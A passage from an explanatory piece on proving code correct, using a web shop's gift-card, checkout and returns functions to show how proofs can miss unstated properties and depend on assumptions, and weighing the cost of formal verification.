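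The proof also covers the attacker's basket of minus €20, where $u$ is −2000, the new balance is 7000 and the amount to pay is zero. All three properties hold, yet the attacker has gained €20. The proof is valid, but nobody had stated that paying with a card must never raise its balance. That property holds only if $u$ is at least zero. A negative total breaks this condition, so the proof fails once the property is added, which reveals the flaw. The owner can find the flaw this way without thinking of negative baskets, but does need to think of the property.

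A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the function. This one assumes that each purchase finishes before the next begins, so it does not rule out the trick with two browser tabs. A proof about `checkout` would have to assume something about the payment company's service. If it wrongly assumed that `charge` takes euros, it could conclude that the shop charges the right amount when it doesn't. The University of Washington notes quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned that he had "only proved" one of his own programs "correct, not tried it."

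The same problem arises if an agent writes both the code and the property. An agent that misread the return policy could prove that `can_return` accepts exactly the days below 30. The owner still has to check the property, as they would check the expected values in a test, although one property may replace many tests.

Cost has been the main obstacle to proving code correct. Brucker (2016) wrote in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that full verification is often too expensive, although researchers had verified the entire kernel (the central part) of some operating systems. Language models can now help write proofs, so the cost has probably fallen. The shop would still gain most from proofs about small, stable pieces of code that handle money, such as `redeem`. A proof about the layout of the refund page would be harder to state and much less valuable.
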